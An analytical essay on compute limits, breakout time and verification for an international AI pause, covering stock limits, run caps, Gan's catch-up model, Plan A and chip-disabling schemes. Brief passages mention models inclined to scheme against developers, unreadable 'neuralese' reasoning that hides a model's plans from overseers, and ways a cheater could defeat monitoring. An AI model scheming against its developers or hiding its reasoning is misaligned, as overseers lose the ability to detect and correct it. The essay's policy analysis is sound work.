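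A stock limit constrains both inputs in this dispute, research labor and experiments, because AI researchers run on chips too, while a run cap constrains neither. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. In proportion, B's ten thousand chips might support tens of thousands. That is more researchers than any AI company employs, but running them all would leave no chips for experiments.

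So g is unlikely to be the same under the two limits. If each country had to rely on its own research, A's methods would improve faster than B's, and the comparison would shift further in favour of the stock limit. But ideas spread, and if A published its results or B stole them, B would benefit from research done on a million chips without owning them.

### Restricting the research itself

MIRI would deal with algorithmic progress by restricting research as well as hardware. Article VIII of a treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) sets out the restrictions. They cover any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make the models more capable or more efficient. They also cover AI outside machine learning, better AI chips, and methods for training on scattered or consumer hardware, which would otherwise let a cheat combine many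 small clusters. An international body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which must stop. The treaty would also ban funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited research.

Such a ban could preserve a good deal of breakout time even if some research continued. If it reduced g from 3 to 1.3, a run that B started after two years would take 2.3 years instead of five months, and it would be 24 years instead of 5.7 before a lawful run at the ceiling could match Grok 4. The 1.3 is only illustrative, because no country has tried to suppress a field of research that so many people already practise.

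Enforcing the ban would be harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and similar methods. MIRI admits that verification would be more difficult if AI systems able to do AI research became widespread. A violator could then use AI in place of researchers who might report the violation. Anthropic's figures suggest that such systems are not far off.

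The law is uncertain too, at least in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The government sued in 1979 to stop a publication from revealing how the hydrogen bomb worked, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether that doctrine violates free speech.

MIRI's second rule limits monitored runs, those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, to methods that existed before the agreement. If inspectors can recognise new methods, g stays at 1 for lawful runs of that size, and the ceiling stops weakening no matter how much secret research goes on.

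The rule does not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody monitors. A party with forbidden methods could use them in these small runs. At g = 3, the runs would match a run at the original ceiling after 4.2 years and Grok 4 after almost ten years. At g = 10, they would match the first after two years and Grok 4 in less than five. MIRI describes this as a second gamble, that no secret research will make 10^22 FLOP enough for superintelligence.

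The approved list does not lengthen breakout time either, because a party that has left the agreement can use every method it knows. The breakout calculation therefore has to use the best methods a defector has, even if its lawful models don't use them. Suppose researchers improve their methods threefold a year for three years and the agreement forbids anyone to use the results. Lawful models would not improve, and an observer who judged by them would expect A to need 14.5 days to match Grok 4, when it would need only about 13 hours.

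Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes the AI Futures Project's plan for a pause, partly because it would create such a store of forbidden methods. Under Plan A, companies may keep looking for new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought argues that a defector could gain a large advantage almost instantly by adopting all the forbidden methods.

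"Almost instantaneously" is probably too strong, because someone has to write the software, combine methods that nobody has used together and find out which of them fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the improvements they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times. Still, engineers could do much of the preparation before the defector leaves the agreement. If research were published, the other parties would at least know what a defector knows. Secret research under a complete ban would produce a smaller stock of unused improvements, but the other parties would not know its size.

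Forethought tentatively prefers the opposite arrangement, in which the parties stop adding hardware and let software advance slowly. One argument is that this choice is easier to reverse, because countries can build more compute later but will be reluctant to destroy what they have already built. The drawback is that better methods still shorten breakout time, as B's example shows. If the parties freeze hardware and methods improve threefold a year, a four-year window shrinks to five months after two years. The frozen stock would remain a useful safeguard only if progress were very slow.

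Forethought also expects software to leak to hidden projects more easily than hardware. It suggests favouring algorithms that work well only with a great deal of compute, and designing lawful hardware and software to be so closely matched that stolen software would run badly on other chips. These measures might hold back a hidden project with a few thousand chips. They would do little against a government that breaks out with its declared data centres, since the software would have been written for those machines.

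## Does the window shrink while everyone complies?

Better methods shorten breakout time under both kinds of limit. Under a run cap, new chips shorten it too, because the cap doesn't stop anyone from buying them. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. If Country A's million chips multiply at that rate, A has 6.8 million after two years of full compliance, while Country B still has ten thousand. A run of Grok 4's size then takes A two days instead of 14.5, or less than six hours if methods also improve threefold a year.

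The lost days matter little to A, since the steps around the run already take longer than the run. It matters more that A could finish a much larger model before anyone responds. In 100 days, a million chips can perform 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, about seven times Grok 4's training compute. After five years of growth at the same rate, A could perform about 4 × 10^29 FLOP in that time, or 800 times Grok 4's.

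### How a follower catches a paused leader

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what this growth does to a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the pause begins, the leader is at 0 and the follower at about −0.058. If the follower then secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused, it advances each month by

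0.0016 × 2^(t/12) × 10^F + 0.106 × (gap to the leader)

where t is the number of months since the pause began and F is the follower's capability.

The first term is the follower's own research. Compute doubles every six months, but research speed grows only with the square root of compute, so it doubles every twelve months. The factor 10^F accounts for better AI helping with AI research. The second term is diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader to the follower, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month.

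At the start of the pause, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If the follower kept up its initial speed, it would catch up in less than eight months. But diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the follower increasingly relies on its own slow research and takes 12 months to catch up.

If the follower complies for a year before it cheats, its breakout time falls to 8.61 months, and after two years it falls to 5.74. The follower has four times as much compute after one year as on the first day, and sixteen times as much after two, so its own research starts two and four times as fast, respectively. The capability gap stays the same, so comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal the shorter breakout time.

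A fixed deadline for detecting cheating can therefore become too slow. Suppose the parties design their monitoring to find any secret programme within a year, which is just fast enough at the beginning. If the follower cheats in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

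Gan then works out when two governments would agree to such a pause and keep to it. Each country's payoff combines its chance of avoiding a catastrophe, its share of control over advanced AI and its costs. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances and succeeds gets 3.2, while the country that keeps pausing gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a joint pause.

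Monitoring makes cheating risky. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. If they discover it before the cheat has caught up, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in the race, where the cheat's payoff is 1.0. Otherwise, the cheat keeps its payoff of 3.2. If catching up takes w months, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Complying is the better choice as long as this chance is at least 32%, because at 32% the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying.

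At the start of the pause, when w is 12, this requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. The required rate rises as w falls. Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m can be at most 0.056.

A voluntary agreement can therefore hold only while each country gains at least as much from the pause as it loses by deterring cheating. With these inputs, the catch-up time must be at least 6.89 months, a threshold called the *critical window*. The follower's catch-up time falls below this threshold after month 18.9. By month 24, monitoring strong enough to deter a breakout would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, and both would rather race.

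Monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating in this sense would still let a country that cheated succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared the forbidden model itself might want that chance below 10%. By the same formula, this would take 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause and cost each country 5.2, more than twice what the pause is worth to it. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time.

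The month in which the agreement fails depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs one month to restart after a finding | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
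| The leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower is six months behind but has the leader's compute | Cannot start |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Cannot start |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. A party that started cheating after that could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

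Equal rivals need a different measure, because a country that is already level overtakes the other as soon as it cheats. The calculation has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress an unrestrained programme makes in its first 12 months, the time available falls from 12 months at the start to 3.86 months after two years. It falls faster than in the main example because a cheat with no leader to copy relies entirely on its own research, the part of its progress that grows with compute.

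### How much weight the dates can bear

All of these inputs are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values that countries place on survival and control, and describes the dates as conditional boundaries rather than estimates of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments.

The date can change a lot under assumptions that are no less plausible. The game assumes that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but the risk is 80% in the scenario that the model's other numbers come from. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart deters nobody. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. If the risk is only 28%, a pause gains the countries so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

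The fall in catch-up time is more robust than the date. It requires only that the gap stays frozen, compute grows and the follower's research speeds up with compute. When Gan doubles the time full-speed development takes to go from 0 to 1 on the capability scale, from 18 months to 36, the catch-up time after two years rises only from 5.74 months to 5.80.

The result also depends on what counts as losing. In the game, a leader loses if it is overtaken during the pause. But even if the leader waits out the full 36 months while the follower advances, it still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The 6.89-month figure is therefore relevant to an agreement whose members fear that a rival will use a temporary lead. If they instead fear anyone having a particular AI model, they need to know how long that model takes to build, regardless of who is ahead.

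Gan lists other simplifications: inspectors never raise false alarms, governments do not renegotiate, and compute grows at a set rate whatever the parties do. False alarms would make cooperation harder, while repeated renewals could make it easier, because each country would have more future cooperation to lose. A pause might also weaken firms' reasons to buy chips, so the window would shrink more slowly. It probably wouldn't stop them buying, since about half of a leading developer's compute already serves customers.

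### If the parties stopped adding chips

Gan does not solve the case in which compute stops growing. The results below for this case are inferred from the equation for the follower's progress, with all other inputs unchanged.

The window doesn't shrink if both countries stop adding chips on the first day, because the factor 2^(t/12) stays at 1. No matter when it breaks out, the follower needs 15.1 months to catch up, or 12 months if it also starts buying chips again at the old rate.

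| When both countries stop adding chips | Catch-up time if the cheat adds none either | Catch-up time if the cheat resumes buying |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 15.1 months | 12 months |
| After one year | 10.4 months | 8.61 months |
| After two years | 6.6 months | 5.74 months |

A freeze preserves the time left when it begins but does not restore time already lost to growth. With a critical window of 6.89 months, a freeze that also bound the cheat could begin as late as month 23 and still keep the agreement workable indefinitely. If the cheat could resume buying, the freeze would have to begin by month 18.9.

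If both countries destroyed 99% of their compute at the start and added none, the follower would need only about 35 months instead of 15.1. The increase is this small because diffusion closes most of the gap, and in this model diffusion needs no chips. That assumption is hard to believe, because a country that steals a better method still has to train a model with it, and on ten thousand chips a run of Grok 4's size takes four years. The equation therefore probably understates the effect of a low stock limit.

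The equation can also be used to compare slower chip growth with better secrecy. According to Gan, halving the rate at which the follower's research capacity grows lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the diffusion of the leader's methods lengthens it to 14.9, so secrecy gains more time at first. But when the equation is solved for two years into the pause, slower growth gives the longer catch-up time, about 9.4 months compared with 6.5 for less diffusion. This is because the effect of slower growth accumulates, and by then the follower's own research accounts for more of its progress. In a pause of several years, limiting hardware therefore gains more time than the initial catch-up times suggest.

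### Plan A's growing stock

The AI Futures Project recommends the opposite in Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Lawfare in August 2026 that in the scenario superintelligence arrives in 2040, but would have come in 2030 if the United States and China had gone as fast as they could. Governments restrain software from about 2030, while companies keep building data centres and most of the remaining progress comes from larger training runs.

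Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the result "dry tinder". The plan is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, but it accumulates the hardware that would make one faster. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 10,000-fold from 2030 to 2040. It grows about fivefold a year until 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. It then grows nearly another 100-fold by 2040, with a fivefold increase in the first year and an average of about 1.6-fold a year after that.

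The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase makes it about 25 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The window still shrinks if research speed depends less strongly on compute. With the square-root rule in the catch-up model, ten times the compute makes research only about 3.2 times as fast. The year would then shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and to less than four days in 2040.

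A better reason to doubt the shortest figures is that some experiments take time however many chips are available. If waiting for them made up just 5% of the original year, the explosion would still take at least 18 days. A few weeks seems a more realistic lower limit than a day, though that would still leave other countries little time to notice and respond.

The starting assumption of a year is uncertain too. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a probability of about 60% that an explosion driven by software alone would compress more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. So a hardware freeze would not rule out an intelligence explosion, but it would keep the parties from making one faster.

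If a hundredfold increase in compute makes the explosion 25 times as fast, then by the same rule a hundredfold cut should stretch the one-year explosion to 25 years. This applies the rule beyond the cases it was meant for, but the result roughly agrees with the AI Futures Project's own calculation that a covert project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade.

Davidson also points out that growth increases the number of companies and countries able to start a dangerously fast explosion. Each would have a reason to start one first, because another might do so and have superintelligence within a week.

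How much all this adds to the danger depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an explosion was coming anyway and was 99% likely to end in human extinction, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, then Plan A would have supplied the compute that made the explosion possible.

The growth rates in Plan A also affect the agreement clock. The catch-up model's fourfold growth a year is close to Plan A's early rate, but the scenario holds AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040, when compute grows much more slowly. With 1.6-fold growth a year, the catch-up time is about 7.3 months after five years, still above the critical 6.89. With twofold growth, the top of the scenario's range, it falls below 6.89 after about three and a half years. This calculation changes only the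 growth rate, although AI would be far more capable in 2035 than at the start of the model's pause and would speed up a cheat's research. It suggests that modest growth weakens a pause much less than rapid growth does.

### Progress through hardware or through software

Davidson leans towards freezing hardware and allowing slow progress through software, the reverse of Plan A. The case for Plan A starts from the fact that algorithms are easier to steal than hardware. A thief can carry an algorithm out on a memory stick, and a hidden project can use it at once. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents need a large building and about 200 megawatts of power. If progress comes mainly from bigger training runs, a project without the hardware cannot keep up. In a comment on *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimates that a covert project would have about a thirtieth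 of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal.

The second argument is that spare compute lets developers use safer methods that are less efficient. Today's models usually reason in words that people can read, which helps developers notice when a model is planning something it shouldn't. Models might be more efficient if they reasoned in internal numbers, known as *neuralese*, but people could not follow that reasoning. Suppose readable reasoning needs ten times as much compute to reach the same capability. Parties whose chip stock has grown a hundredfold could ban neuralese and still progress, while parties with a frozen stock would have to accept less capable AI or training runs ten times as long.

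Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage but doubts it will last, because someone will eventually have to learn how to make neuralese systems safe. Under a hardware freeze, the parties would have less capable AI to help them do this, but there would also be far fewer chips available for a rapid buildup. Under Plan A, they would have more capable AI to help, but could lose control of events more quickly if the deal failed.

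Both plans depend on regulators being able to slow software progress, and some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubt that they can. One commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a new training dataset with its regulator's approval. The dataset seems only to make a chatbot more pleasant to use, but it also makes the model slightly smarter. American officials are busy with other complaints, and by the time they raise the matter, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. Months later, tests suggest that it also makes models more inclined to scheme against their developers, but undoing it would now take an agreement among heads of government. The commenter does not think such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and has more faith in governments' ability to control chips and chipmaking equipment.

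Plan A suggests that openness could help slow algorithmic progress. Since companies must publish their algorithms, they could not profit by keeping a discovery to themselves and would have less reason to look for one. In the same discussion, another commenter quotes Romeo Dean, a co-author, as conceding that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation rather than openness.

If regulators could only halve the pace, methods that would have improved threefold a year would still improve about 1.7-fold, or around 240-fold over ten years. Under Plan A, that gain would come on top of 10,000 times as much compute. But the same failure would undermine a software-led plan, where the pace of software is the only thing left to regulate. Doubts about regulators are therefore a reason to freeze chips, but not a reason to rely on a freeze to keep progress slow.

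One contributor to the scenario has proposed that governments get around this by heavily restricting the supply of chips. They would expect algorithms to keep improving, but much more slowly for lack of compute. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That estimate depends on how heavily research relies on chips for experiments, which is unsettled.

The two sides also worry about different failures. Progress through hardware is safer against a covert project, which can steal ideas but not data centres. If the agreement collapses, everyone starts racing with the chips they have, so it is safer for progress to have come through software. By the AI Futures Project's own estimates, collapse is more likely. The defender who commented on *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at about 50%, and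 the chance that a covert project reaches AI better than top human experts by then without being noticed at about 10%.

Those estimates favour Davidson's view, unless the chips are destroyed when the deal collapses. Plan A would have each country destroy the other's data centres after a breach. If that worked, a new race would begin with small reserve stocks, and most of the extra speed would be gone. Plan A argues that the threat can be made reliable enough to justify building the chips. Davidson expects governments to hesitate to destroy most of their own economies' computing power.

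Plan A would also narrow the gap between the United States and China. According to Forethought, the American share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. Publishing algorithms would remove much of America's lead in methods. Davidson worries that China would then be better placed to win a race. In Gan's model, the agreement would also be harder to keep, because near equals have less time to respond to a breakout. A hardware freeze would preserve the American advantage in chips, which may allow more time to respond but gives China less reason to sign.

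## How much breakout time do the other parties need?

Once a party begins to break out, the others have to detect it, confirm that it is a breach, decide what to do and then do it, all before the forbidden model exists. An agreement gives enough warning if

detection + confirmation + decision + action < breakout time

The Washington Institute, an American think tank that studies the Middle East, used a shorter version of this sum for Iran. It added detection time and action time, meaning the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance. It warned that both were hard to estimate because disputes and administrative delays could easily take several months.

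### How long each step takes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, sets deadlines for detecting the diversion of nuclear material. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) gives inspectors one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The deadlines roughly follow how long a country would need to turn each material into weapon parts.

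On the same principle, inspectors would have to check on Country A every few days, because its million chips can complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 14.5 days. Country B would need four years to complete the same run with its ten thousand chips, so a yearly visit might be enough.

Inspectors in Iran ran into this problem as breakout time shrank. Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent wars, quotes an unnamed American diplomat who warned that Iran's breakout time would soon approach the margin of error. Inspectors visited only about once a week, and Iran was "not good about keeping cameras on". The Washington Institute expected inspectors to notice a violation within two weeks at worst if Iran didn't try to hide it, but A's run would be almost finished after two weeks.

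Confirmation takes longer, because the accused party can offer an innocent explanation and inspectors have to check it. In September 2003, after inspectors had found extensive violations in Iran, the IAEA's board asked for a report within three months, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015). An AI breach may be no easier to confirm, because if a data centre's records don't account for all its chip time, the cause could be a secret training run or bad bookkeeping.

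The political decision is the hardest step to predict. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, more than three years after the board asked for its report. A government acting alone can move much faster if it already believes the danger is serious. The United States considered one year enough to organise a diplomatic or military response to an Iranian breakout, according to the Washington Institute.

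The time the other parties need depends on how they respond. A government that had prepared might sabotage a training run or bomb a data centre within hours. Sanctions take months to work, and cutting off the supply of chips does little against a country that already has a million.

Suppose detection takes two weeks and confirmation three months, as in the Iranian examples, and allow four months for the decision and three for action. The last two figures are guesses. The other parties would then need ten and a half months, which is far too long to stop A, even if A has done no research in advance and needs five months of chip time. They could stop B, whose breakout takes four years, even if inspectors took up to three years to notice it. But they would be too late if B could add ten thousand chips a month from the first day, which shortens its run to 8.8 months. They would also be too late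 if B started after two years in which methods improved threefold a year, because its whole breakout would then take about seven months.

The parties could decide faster if they agreed in advance what counts as a breach and how they will respond, but a government would still need time to carry out the response.

### What inspectors must see under each limit

A stock limit requires inspectors to know how many chips a party has and where they are. A run cap also requires them to know what the chips are doing, which is much harder to check. Training and ordinary use consist of the same basic arithmetic, and the code that would distinguish them is among the most sensitive information a developer has.

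*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long it would take to get various verification methods ready. It assumes strong political support and a cheater with the resources of a major state.

| Method | What it checks | Time to get ready, estimated in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, inspections and cameras | Number and place | Under 1 year |
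| Joint monitoring of everything entering or leaving a site | Number and place | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer distant servers | Place | 2–4 years |
| Limits on the links between groups of chips | Use | Under 1 year |
| Repeating samples of the declared work | Use | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring devices beside the chips | Use | 2–5 years |

Inspectors can count chips by checking identification numbers, placing cameras and watching the exits, without reading any code. Fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips, so tracking new chips from the factory is fairly easy. Finding existing chips is difficult, as the estimates of hidden stocks show.

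To enforce a run cap, inspectors have to account for nearly all of a party's chip time. A's chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes, or 0.008% of a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.99% of A's chip time to rule out a single run of that size in a year. To rule out a run of Grok 4's size, they would have to account for 96%. For B, they would have to account for about 99.2% to rule out a 10^24 FLOP run, and B's chips could not complete a run of Grok 4's size within a year.

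Accounts that precise may be impossible. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer might report a run of 10^25 FLOP on chips that performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A cheating developer could overstate the repetition and use the difference for something else.

Inspectors could instead make large runs impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and a slow connection to everything else. It could still generate text for customers but could not usefully join a large training run. This needs only existing technology and no access to code. But the slow connection might also prevent lawful work with images and video, and better methods of training across distant sites could defeat the limits. If the limits worked, they would also lengthen A's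 breakout, since A would have to rewire its data centres before starting a large run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. The three hardware layers are security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. These three could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware checks until researchers make substantial progress.

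They also assume uses of thousands of chips over several months. A breakout on a million chips could be over in weeks, so the checks would have to run continuously and someone would have to read the results immediately.

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report, that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They say only that systems to detect and respond to emergencies in AI computation would "maybe" be possible by then. These judgements are cautious because they assume that developers can split training among small data centres with little loss and that methods improve quickly. Astral Codex Ten was more optimistic in July 2026, and expected the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one to two years.

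Until such hardware is ready, a run cap would have to rely mostly on informants, intelligence and limits on the links between chips. A stock limit could start with inspectors and cameras. It also gives inspectors more time, because an error they correct after six months matters much less when the run takes four years.

### Proposed targets

The one-year target for Iran was controversial. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, critics of the deal complained it had achieved "only" a year.

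An advocate of an AI pause argued in September 2026 for aiming at a breakout time of at least two to three years, to be confident that the true figure is at least one year and that slow institutions have time to react. A pause designed to give three years might give only one, and a pause designed to give one year might give only four months. The advocate expects larger errors than in the nuclear case because AI speeds up its own development. A model halfway to dangerous capabilities can help researchers build its successor, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help a country enrich the rest.

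A threefold margin is small, because uncertainty about numerical precision and utilisation alone can change the length of B's run by a factor of about three. After two years of algorithmic progress, that run could take anywhere from four days to a year and a half, depending on which published estimate of progress is used. A fixed limit chosen to give three years could therefore give well under one year.

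The September proposal deals with this by letting the parties tighten the limits as they learn more. They could reduce both the number of chips and the capability of the best model that anyone may keep. For example, if someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority might order the best permitted model destroyed and fall back to an earlier one that was less capable by about the same amount.

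Negotiators can trade one limit against the other. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) compares the parts of the nuclear calculation to sliders. Negotiators could allow more stockpiled uranium and keep breakout time the same if they reduced the number of centrifuges. For AI, the September proposal suggests that allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing only the older Fable 5.0 with twice as many chips.

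The formula for training time gives a similar result if the older model can serve as a starting point. If an existing model already contains half the training that the target requires, the parties must halve the chip limit to keep the same breakout time. Destroying the better model's weights would restore the higher limit, but anyone could still start from the best model whose weights are already public. According to the proposal, such open models are only six to eight months behind the leading ones.

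For a run of Grok 4's size, the targets translate into these limits on each party:

| Target for the run | H100-equivalents at the start | After two years, if methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 119,000 | 13,000 |
| 1 year | 40,000 | 4,400 |
| 2 years | 20,000 | 2,200 |
| 3 years | 13,000 | 1,500 |

The table assumes that no party has hidden chips, new supplies or a useful partly trained model. Even the four-month target would require the parties to give up nearly all their current chips.

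Scher and Thiergart suggest that the agreement's checks and enforcement should make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. For A's 14.5-day run, that would mean about four years, the same as B's time under its stock limit.

The four months Finke recommends is a notice period for lawful withdrawal. It is short so that members are free to act before a country outside the agreement can finish a data centre that matches theirs. In an earlier survey of 86 international agreements, four months is at the 28th percentile, so most have longer notice periods.

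Finke assumes that members can neither shut off one another's chips nor reliably predict or prevent construction elsewhere. If members could predict such construction, they could give notice earlier, so a longer notice period would be acceptable. If construction became faster, the period would have to be shorter. The period is a poor guide to how long it takes to stop a member that leaves without notice.

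Another measure comes from the American export rule of January 2025, which would have limited most countries outside a group of close allies to about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, with larger allowances for approved companies. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. On one reading, the limits would have kept buyers about a year behind the leading developers.

A country's distance behind the leader is different from its breakout time. With 50,000 chips, a country would need about nine and a half months for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and about two years for the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP of the largest models of 2026. If an agreement stopped the leader, that country could use the time to catch up. Gan's critical window of 6.89 months, by contrast, measures whether a pause leaves enough time to deter cheating, but it depends on illustrative numbers.

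### Could the other side disable a large stock?

A large chip stock might be safe if the party holding it would lose the use of the chips after a breach. The AI Futures Project proposes two ways to arrange this in Plan A, which Daniel Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026.

The first is to make chips that work only while they keep receiving codes from the rival country. American chips would need codes from China, and Chinese chips codes from the United States. If China stopped sending codes, the American chips would stop working when their last code expired. If each code lasted one day, a million chips could perform at most 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP after receiving their last code, or 7% of Grok 4's training compute.

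That makes action fast, but China would still have to detect the breach, confirm it and decide to withhold the codes. If this took two weeks, A's run would be almost complete before the last code expired. The codes would help more if the chips stopped by default. Scher and Thiergart describe licences that a regulator renews only if the chips pass a check, such as a comparison between their memory and the declared work. The chips would then stop after an unexplained result, without anyone having to decide on a punishment. But whenever a check went wrong, a lot of lawful business would stop too, so governments would be under pressure to renew the licences anyway.

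The lock also has to withstand a government with physical access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough. They think engineers could design and test a tamper-proof enclosure for existing chips in less than two years, while building the same protection into new chips might take three to five years. Replacing a large share of the world's chips would then take more than a year.

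The second method is physical, because governments may distrust such a lock. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands. Seizing sites far from the owner's home territory is meant to be less likely to start a war than a missile strike near Washington.

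Both methods apply to data centres that the parties build after the deal. Their purpose is to restore roughly the position before the deal, so at best the parties would recover the breakout time they had when they signed. With today's chip stocks, that would be a matter of weeks.

### Davidson's objections

In the Forethought essay on dry tinder, Davidson doubts that this destruction would happen in time. If an intelligence explosion on Plan A's later stocks took only days, even a short delay could be fatal.

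His first objection is that detection may be too slow. A country that breaks the deal could first compromise the monitoring equipment, perhaps with millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses. It could also copy its new models and methods to a safe place before the other side destroyed its data centres, and would then have a large head start in the race to rebuild. Davidson suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse to help attack the monitoring system.

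Kokotajlo proposes publishing the activity of research data centres as it happens. If auditors came once a month, a company could misbehave as soon as they left, or disguise dangerous work as harmless research. Live records would let competing companies and foreign governments notice a problem almost at once. This deals well with an open violation or a mistake, but less well with Davidson's case, in which the records themselves are false. Even if waiting for experiments stretched the explosion to a few weeks, that would help only a government that was ready to act, not one that still had to consult its allies.

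The second objection is that destruction may be too slow. The country in breach could disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt the other side's armed forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson would therefore ban each country's military from the region around its own sites. Kokotajlo argues for using codes and foreign sites together, which would mean a country had to defeat both.

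A third power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up and put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could destroy all of Europe's data centres alone. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones within its reach, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

Davidson worries most that a government would be able to destroy a cheating country's data centres but choose not to. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from attacking in nuclear deterrence would here stop them from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return.

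China would also be worse off in the race that followed, because the two countries' reserves would be in the same proportion as their compute before the deal, when China had only a tenth as much as the United States. Each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and automated industry, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. Both countries would lose most of their physical economies, and the companies that owned the factories and other industry would lobby hard against this.

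Kokotajlo accepts that destruction would cause huge losses, and thinks it should. Otherwise, governments might threaten it over tariffs. With losses that large, they will use it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival's bid to dominate them, and settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy.

But a breach may look only moderately dangerous. Kokotajlo imagines a new American president who favours AI, and companies that claim to have found a safe way to build superintelligence. Other countries aren't convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to wreck the world economy over a disaster that might not happen, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo considers this a real risk, but argues that the world would still have gained several years to study AI and examine the companies' claims.

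That may be a good defence of Plan A as a whole, but it requires accepting the point about breakout time. If governments might not act at all, there is no reliable upper limit on how long they will take to decide, and faster detection cannot make up for that.

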